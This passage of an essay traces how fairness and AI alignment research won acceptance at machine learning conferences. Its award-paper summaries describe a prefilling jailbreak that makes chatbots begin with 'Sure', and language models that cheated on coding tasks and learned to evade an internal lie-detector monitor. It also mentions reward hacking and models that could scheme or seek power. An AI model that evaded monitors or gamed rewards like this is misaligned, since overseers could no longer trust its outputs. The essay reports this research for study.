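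In 2018–2020 this kind of work appeared mainly at workshops, at FAT\* and in journals. Judging by the contents list in PMLR's proceedings, about five of the 17 papers at the first FAT\* conference were mainly about law, philosophy or policy. They included a paper on the European "right to explanation" and one that argued for using risk assessment to decide how to help defendants instead of predicting what they would do. Two of the five are only one page long, presumably because the full versions were for other publications. This suits legal scholars, who need journal articles. In 2019 FAT\* published a history of fairness in educational testing, and in 2020 it published a paper on how fairness researchers handle race. Anna Lauren Hoffmann's influential critique of anti-discrimination thinking came out in a communication journal.

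Weinberg's survey cannot show what share of such work appeared at each conference, because she concentrated her search of conference papers on FAT\*.

Two papers from ICML 2018 allow a closer comparison. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* warned that the usual fairness criteria can backfire, because borrowers who default end up with worse credit scores. Green and Lily Hu also criticized these criteria, in a paper presented at a workshop at the same conference. They argued that a system can satisfy any of them and still serve an unjust purpose, so choosing a criterion cannot settle whether the system is fair.

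Both papers warned against trusting a fairness formula. One had a mathematical model, theorems and an experiment on credit scores, and it won a best paper award. Green and Hu's was written in prose and was a workshop paper. We would expect this if reviewers welcomed criticism of fairness research when the critics used mathematics and experiments. But the two papers made different arguments, and Green and Hu may have written theirs for the workshop, which was set up for debate.

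That doubt applies to the whole case, because reviews of rejected papers are private and outsiders cannot tell how many of these critics tried the main track first. Many had little reason to, since law schools do not promote people for NeurIPS papers, and from 2018 FAT\* offered an audience interested in hearing from lawyers and sociologists. The critics' absence from the main track could be almost entirely their own choice.

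Even so, the case counts against the view that present harms and law were sufficient, because the critics could point to both and still did not become a regular part of the main track. Lack of money does not seem to have been the obstacle either, at least later on. Weinberg did her survey with a grant from a fairness programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Amazon, and she used part of the article to criticise the programme's assumptions.

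ICML changed its rules about form in 2024, when it opened a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view and need no new result. In 2026 the track's honourable mention went to a paper arguing that deepfake research neglects people whose faces appear in sexual images without their consent. The main prize went to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann. They argue that censors can also use methods for stopping a model from producing harmful text. LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026) lists their examples, which include Chinese companies that filter political content and Elon Musk's public attempts to steer the answers of his chatbot Grok.

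*Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that two track chairs chose these papers from the area chairs' nominations, looking for neglected issues, good evidence and fair treatment of other views. Critics of both kinds of research did well once ICML accepted prose arguments on their own terms. Attitudes to both subjects had also changed by then, so the new track may not fully explain the critics' success.

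### How alignment moved into language models

The human-preferences method of 2017 is useful when people can recognise a good result, such as good writing, but cannot write a formula for it. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had people choose the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model on their choices, and used it to tune a language model. In one run, a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that kind of text.

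NeurIPS accepted the next two papers that developed the method further. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a model to summarize online posts. They also measured a failure that alignment researchers had long warned about. When the model trained for too long against the learned reward, its predicted scores kept rising but people liked its summaries less. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size that had not had this training. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a similar method.

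Researchers also began to build shared tests. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, came out in 2021. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. Tests like this gave alignment researchers a common benchmark, as COMPAS had given fairness researchers, though on a smaller scale.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented alignment in terms that machine learning researchers already used, alongside the problems of making systems robust, monitoring them, and reducing the hazards of using them. It cited evidence that language models invent explanations and sometimes give worse answers than they could. It argued for starting early with examples from ordinary engineering: the internet's designers neglected security at first, and Boeing took shortcuts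 with the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people.

The paper still emphasized long-term risks, so Hendrycks and colleagues had not dropped the speculative part of the case, but they had given readers who doubted it other reasons to care. Nicholas Carlini, one of the group, had co-written *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Given that history, the group advised researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one simplified measure of robustness.

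### When alignment papers began to win awards

In 2023, NeurIPS made *Direct Preference Optimization* a runner-up for its outstanding paper award, which seems to have been the first clear main-track honour for alignment after 2018. The paper, by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, showed how to train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

The usual method looks for a model π that earns a high reward r without straying too far from the original model, π₀. The best such π satisfies

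r(answer) = β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) + C,

where β sets the penalty for straying and C depends only on the question. The 2017 method predicts a person's choice between two options from the difference between their rewards. When both options answer the same question, C cancels out. The probability that the person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

σ(β log(π(1)/π₀(1)) − β log(π(2)/π₀(2))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A researcher can adjust π directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

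This paper was much closer in form to a fairness paper than *Inverse Reward Design* was. It had a short derivation and used public data, including about 170,000 dialogues, labelled with human preferences, from the AI company Anthropic. Others could easily produce variations on it. But it also made chatbots cheaper to train, so the honour may have had little to do with safety.

ICML's 2024 award is better evidence. The conference named *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, one of its ten best papers. In the paper's experiments, two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge cannot read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

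*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) introduced the idea, but the debaters in its experiment could only reveal single pixels of a handwritten digit. By 2024, researchers had models that could write arguments and a public set of reading-comprehension questions to test them on. Khan and colleagues still motivated their work with future models that know more than the people checking them. ICML's committee honoured the paper, which suggests that a speculative motivation was acceptable when the experiment was good. By then, however, such models also seemed much closer.

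In 2025 ICLR gave one of its three outstanding paper awards to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They showed that training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly changes the first few words of its answers. If an attacker can make the chatbot begin with "Sure", it may go on to comply. They then trained models to refuse even after starting to comply, which made several attacks less effective.

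*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, received an honourable mention at ICML 2026. The researchers trained language models on coding tasks that encourage cheating, and penalised the models whenever a lie detector monitoring their internal activity flagged them. Some models kept cheating openly. Others learned to evade the detector, either by changing their internal activity or by writing text that made the cheating look acceptable. A strong penalty, combined with a limit on how far the model could move from its original behaviour, prevented this.

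Agarwal and colleagues report that the selection committee saw anonymised papers. The committee called the problem important but found the talk of deception and honesty "somewhat anthropomorphic". Reviewers in 2017 and 2018 had made similar complaints about "strong AI" and "safe", so some of alignment's vocabulary could still irritate experts who valued the work. Two of the four programme chairs who drew up the shortlist, Alekh Agarwal and Miroslav Dudik, had co-written *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*.

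Alignment papers still do not routinely win awards. *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (AIhub, 2025) lists six outstanding papers. None is clearly about alignment, though one trains chatbots to find out what a user really wants. NeurIPS (2025) honoured seven papers, including a borderline case on how similar different models' answers are. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) lists two winners and an honourable mention, none of them on alignment. NeurIPS (2026) was due to meet in December and had not announced its awards by late November.

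One year's award list is weak evidence either way. At ICLR in 2026, one committee member did the initial screening for each of the 36 candidates, and seven of the 12 members put nothing forward. ICML named ten best papers in 2024 and two in 2018, so every subject had more chances in 2024. If 3% of the 2024 papers were about alignment, random choice would have given the subject at least one award about 26% of the time. The awards show that selection committees treated alignment as a normal subject, but not that they favoured it.

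### Why alignment's later success is hard to explain

Within a few years, alignment research gained better data, better experiments, real products, visible failures and more money. Companies needed alignment methods to make chatbots that people would pay for, so they hired large teams to work on those methods. Later surveys found that machine learning researchers had also come to value the problem more. Any of these changes could have led to more papers, better papers or more favorable reviewers.

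NeurIPS accepted the summarisation paper two years before ChatGPT's release, and the paper on following instructions about two months before it. Most of the change in surveyed attitudes between 2016 and 2023 had also happened by the summer of 2022. ChatGPT's popularity therefore cannot have started the shift, although all the awards came after its release. But the preferences method had by then reached commercial language models, so the order of events does not show how much of the shift came from better experiments and how much from useful products.

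Ties to a community outside academia are the only factor that changed little. For example, Adam Gleave, who co-wrote *The Obfuscation Atlas*, runs FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Such ties did not prevent alignment from becoming respectable, but anonymous judging would have hidden them, and they may have carried less stigma by 2026.

The table sets the three cases against the six proposed explanations.

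| Explanation | Adversarial examples | Fairness research without theorems | Alignment after 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definitions and public datasets | Supports: a simple score and shared images drew many papers | Supports: the same harms without a score led mostly to other venues | Supports, but much else changed |
| Present harms and law | Weakens: few documented victims and no legal standard | Weakens: the critics had both | Supports the part about harms, since failures became visible; says little about law |
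| Speculative framing | Weakens slightly: the attackers were often hypothetical | No test | Weakens: a paper about overseeing future models won an award |
| Conceptual style | Fits: the papers had experiments | Supports, unless authors simply preferred other venues | Supports: debate won its award with a large experiment |
| Ties to a community outside academia | No test | No test | Weakens slightly: the ties remained |
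| Sponsorship | Fits: Google Brain was heavily involved | Weakens slightly: at least one critic had a grant from a fairness programme | Fits, but much else changed |

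## What did safety researchers learn from the comparison?

Safety researchers wrote a good deal about how to make academics take their subject seriously, but they seldom used fairness as an example. Of the works discussed below, only a 2020 post by Andrew Critch draws an explicit lesson from fairness research, and that lesson is mainly about regulation. Works not covered here may do so too. The others discussed below give general advice on winning over machine learning researchers, and some of that advice predates fairness's success at NIPS.

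### Long-term worries as ordinary accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to describe alignment in terms that ordinary machine learning researchers could accept. Amodei and his five coauthors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and four of them advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research the same year. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. They thought such extreme cases were not needed and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They defined an accident as unintended harm caused by a mistake in the machine learning, such as a wrong objective or careless training. This definition covers superintelligent machines as well as simpler ones, and they used the example of a robot that cleans offices.

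"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed five problems and suggested experiments for each. One was avoiding side effects. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses a point for every second it takes. The direct route takes three seconds but knocks over a vase, and going around the vase takes four. The robot breaks the vase because the direct route scores 7 points and the longer one scores 6. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might damage, including the walls and the electrical sockets.

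A more general solution is to penalise any change to the room, so that the robot maximises

points for the task − λ × d(sₜ, s₀).

Here s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ is its state now, d measures how different they are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The robot also loses points when a person comes in and moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop them. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can be harmful, for instance if the robot is holding something heavy. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constant change or as none.

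Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory, but this has odd results too. A button that cuts off power to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. A robot penalised for influence might also smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

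Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still work on preventing AI systems from causing harmful side effects. Amodei and colleagues expected this problem to matter more as systems became more capable, but their argument for starting work on it did not depend on that. By 2020, NeurIPS reviewers were accepting papers on side effects, although they still complained about toy experiments.

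The agenda appeared online, not at a conference, so we cannot tell from it how reviewers would have treated the new framing. It also owed little to fairness research. In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues express strong support for work on fairness, privacy, security and other subjects, but say they are writing about a different class of problem. Near the end, they list discrimination among several related problems and expect some useful overlap. They could hardly have treated fairness as a success to copy, because they published in June 2016, before NIPS had accepted the equalized odds paper. They distinguished their work from MIRI's, which they described as more philosophical and less concerned with modern machine learning.

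### Were the accidents realistic?

Researchers who studied real failures doubted that the imaginary cleaning robot was a good guide to them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper from the AI Now Institute at New York University, compared three of the five problems with failures in practice.

One of the three was safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing serious damage. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to identify her as she crossed the road, and the operator, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the driver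 could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much. Safety researchers had worked on how to make a system interruptible, but the driver in this case could already interrupt the system and didn't.

Another case concerned oversight when good feedback is hard to get. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on an IBM system meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law kept patient records out of its training data, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug after a study of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Those four cases did not change the system's predictions. The project closed before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

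Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers focus too much on the developer's control over a system and too little on companies, users and the people it affects. They also object to the assumption that designers mean well, since a company may knowingly build something that benefits it at other people's expense. Critics of technical fairness research made much the same complaint about its focus on error rates.

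Three chosen cases cannot show how often organisations are to blame and how often algorithms are. The technical problem also mattered in both crashes, because a car that had recognised what was in front of it might have stopped in time. But the criticism shows a drawback of describing alignment as a present-day problem. People are likely to compare a story about today's systems with accident reports, which they cannot do with a story about superintelligence.

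### Critch's lesson from fairness

Critch, whose earlier paper led to the work on negotiable reinforcement learning, was more interested in what fairness research had done for society. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) rated ten research fields by how much they might help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

His argument starts with what he calls governance demands, social and political pressures on the people who build AI, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not lead to human extinction." Lawmakers and professional bodies usually adopt a demand as a rule only if it seems technically achievable. Companies can easily claim that nobody could comply if the necessary methods are ten years of research away, but that excuse is harder to believe once the methods exist. A company that meets the demand also shows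 that its competitors could.

Computer scientists can make a demand more legitimate by publishing ways to meet it, and Critch thought fairness researchers had done this. In his view, the public already wanted fair systems, and the researchers' methods for building them made the idea of governing AI more credible. He wanted safety researchers to predict what the public would demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions early. For example, he expected a demand for fair ways of combining many people's wishes into one decision, which is the subject of computational social choice. He also warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were, because false claims would make later claims less believable.

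The table gives some of his scores out of ten, which he called entirely subjective. Neglect is how far a field's technical progress falls short of what he thinks it needs, however much people talk about the field. The figures for 2030 are his predictions.

| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
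| Reducing side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Making models interpretable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Critch's neglect score for preference learning, which includes the reward learning papers that NIPS accepted, fell by four points between 2015 and 2020, as much as his score for fairness. So by his estimates, fairness had not gained attention faster than the kind of alignment research that competed with it at conferences. He preferred fairness because he thought it more useful. He expected companies to use preference learning mainly to sell products sooner, which would leave governments less time to agree on rules.

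He had other hopes for fairness research. It makes computer scientists think about values that serve a whole society and about the social setting of what they build. It could also make them more sensitive to abuses of power, since it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. But he acknowledged that most fairness researchers did not have extinction in mind.

This lesson is about the uses of research and doesn't directly explain why reviewers accepted it. It fits the idea that present harms helped fairness research, since Critch treats the public demand as older than the research that answered it. The history of discrimination law gives his argument less support. US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule long before anyone had published an algorithm for satisfying it, so lawmakers do not always wait for computer scientists to show that a demand is feasible. Rules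 specifically for AI may be different, because companies know much more than regulators about what the technology can do.

### What other safety researchers replied

Several safety researchers replied to Critch in the comments. Daniel Filan thought Critch was too ready to treat public demands as good ones. He argued that established companies can influence regulators until the rules mostly keep out competitors, and that voters sometimes support rules on subjects they know little about. Filan wanted researchers to help only with demands that deserved it. Critch agreed, but said he valued fairness as a demand in its own right, because people fight less when things are fairer. He did not mind that technical researchers had not yet found the best definition of fairness. He cared more that they were thinking about it at all.

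Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of technology was holding back regulation. Makers of medical devices have to document how they develop and test a product, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep the product off the market. Governments could apply the same procedure to companies that build powerful AI without any new research on fairness or interpretability. His example is strong because such a system already exists. It works less well for a demand like "AI should not deceive people", because an inspector also needs a way to test whether a product complies.

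Rohin Shah defended reward learning on Critch's own terms. He argued that most public demands will be vague phrases, such as "fairness". Someone has to work out which behaviour satisfies the phrase, train a system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. Reward learning provides the training step. On this view, alignment methods could one day help meet demands for fairness, and the two fields would be useful to each other for more than public relations.

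Paul Christiano made the more familiar argument that if developers can control what their systems are trying to do, fewer systems will do things nobody wants. He did not see why Critch rated that so low. A commenter called Nisan added that better alignment methods might legitimise the demand that companies not sell products that act against everyone's wishes.

### Designing problems for machine learning researchers

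In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, an undergraduate on leave from Yale, gave much more practical advice in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They thought machine learning researchers were very good at improving anything they could measure. They therefore advised safety researchers to turn a distant worry into a small problem that resembles it, choose an objective measure of success, and build a dataset or benchmark on which many groups could compare methods. The researchers should then submit their results to anonymous reviewers, who would have to be convinced that the work was worth publishing.

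Fairness researchers had done something very similar with equalized odds and the Adult dataset. But Hendrycks and Woodside based their advice on machine learning in general, where benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had driven years of progress. They also argued that mathematical theory had contributed little to recent advances in neural networks. MIRI, by contrast, had looked for questions that did not suit existing fields.

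Hendrycks and Woodside's treatment of honesty shows how the method works. The long-term worry is that a capable system could hide its plans until people can no longer stop it. They reduce this to the narrower question of whether a model's output matches what the model internally represents as true. Researchers can study that on existing models, and Hendrycks and Woodside expected the idea to be "a very easy sell" to the machine learning community.

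Hendrycks and colleagues had already followed this approach in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They also argued, much as Critch did, that regulators can set stricter and more practical standards when researchers have solutions ready. They included fairness among the values that future systems should learn, along with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve.

Hendrycks later explained, in the fifth post of the series, that the paper had left out a long discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He and his co-authors had written the paper for academics, and he thought many of them were not ready to read such a discussion. The post revisits many of the same problems and explains how each one relates to existential risk.

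This is the clearest admission by a safety researcher of adapting a paper to what academics would accept. It is good evidence of what the group expected from its readers, but weaker evidence of what those readers thought. Most machine learning researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey agreed that Russell's argument pointed at an important problem, so the group may have been too pessimistic. But Russell's short passage does not mention extinction, so a reader could accept it and still dislike a long discussion of how humanity might end.

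### What it might cost to please reviewers

Research on adversarial examples had already shown that a problem researchers can measure may not be the one that matters. Hendrycks and Woodside list similar criticisms of their own proposals. Studies of dishonest models, for instance, often use contrived situations in which researchers push a model into lying. More subtly, rewarding honesty might produce models that tend to seek power but do not represent that tendency internally, and such models would pass the honesty test while still being dangerous.

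Defenders of benchmarks can reply that an imperfect test is easier to criticise and replace than an argument with no test. Work on adversarial examples supports this to some extent, since its usual rules were so explicit that Gilmer and colleagues could show they were unrealistic. But a popular benchmark takes time to replace, and researchers had already worked on this one for years before that criticism.

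Another drawback of designing research to please machine learning reviewers is that it may make AI more powerful, since reviewers have reason to like methods that produce more useful models. Critch predicted in 2020 that companies would use preference learning to bring products to market sooner, and two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with preference learning. Whether that made the world less safe depends on whether Christiano was right that better control of AI reduces the danger.

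Hendrycks and Woodside made this objection central to their programme. They wanted researchers to show by measurement that a safety method did not also improve a model's general abilities. They therefore preferred honesty to truthfulness as a goal, because a model can become more truthful simply by knowing more. They also advised against training models on people's preferences between, say, two summaries, since people tend to prefer the work of a smarter model. In 2020, NeurIPS had accepted a paper that trained a model this way. An author who follows both parts of their advice has to persuade reviewers without showing gains in general ability, which are one of the easiest ways to impress them.

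Researchers are also less candid when they leave out the main reason for their work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* did not fully describe the risk that most concerned some of the people who chose its problems, so readers had to judge which problems deserved attention without that information. A reader who discovers this later may trust the next paper less. Critch warned against exaggeration out of a similar concern that people must be able to believe what researchers tell them.

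The omission was only partial, though, because the paper openly emphasised long-term risks. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem's importance by whether progress would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes", and gave their top rating to the problem of systems that exploit flaws in their objectives. An attentive reviewer could have worked out the motive. Researchers in every field choose which reasons to present to which readers, and a designer's worries about extinction don't make a benchmark less accurate. But the omission matters more in a paper that sets priorities, because the motive affects its conclusions.

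### Did separation from academia help?

Some safety researchers adapted their work to conferences, while others stopped trying to publish there. By the mid-2020s, companies and nonprofits were doing much of the field's research, and people still disagreed about whether working outside universities was an advantage.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, several researchers explain why they or their colleagues work outside academia. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond any university's budget. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may see writing papers as a waste of time.

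Peer review had also become less attractive. Some overworked reviewers were using ChatGPT to review papers, a practice ICML condemned. Comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum came quickly and were often detailed.

The case against separate venues is that the people who write and comment in them often share the same assumptions. According to Transformer, language-processing researchers were frustrated that newcomers to interpretability were rediscovering existing methods because they did not engage with academic venues. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with 1970s research on ape language. They argued that in both cases a close-knit group that hoped or feared it would find something was likely to read too much into its results. Companies can also hold their research to different standards depending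 on its conclusions. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides.

Some safety researchers shared these concerns. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 whether their community had made any big mistakes. Their answers differed, but common themes included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular, and putting people off with strange or extreme views. The sample was not representative, and nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised MIRI. The interviews are also not fully independent of the Transformer article, because David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI contributed to both.

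The critics make the stronger case about scrutiny, and the defenders about speed. But researchers can have their own venues and still get outside review. Fairness researchers had a separate conference, FAT\*, which used referees and attracted lawyers and social scientists. Joining the Alignment Forum, by contrast, requires earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Safety nonprofits can still publish at the main conferences, as FAR.AI did with the paper that ICML honoured in 2026.

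Krueger remembers that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", which supports the idea that it had a poor reputation. But in 2023 he gave three other reasons why safety researchers outside universities did not publish at machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy with other things. He did not list fear of unfair reviewers. People may be reluctant to admit such a fear, and the reasons in 2017 could have been different, but Krueger's list suggests that many alignment papers were missing from conferences because nobody had tried to write them.
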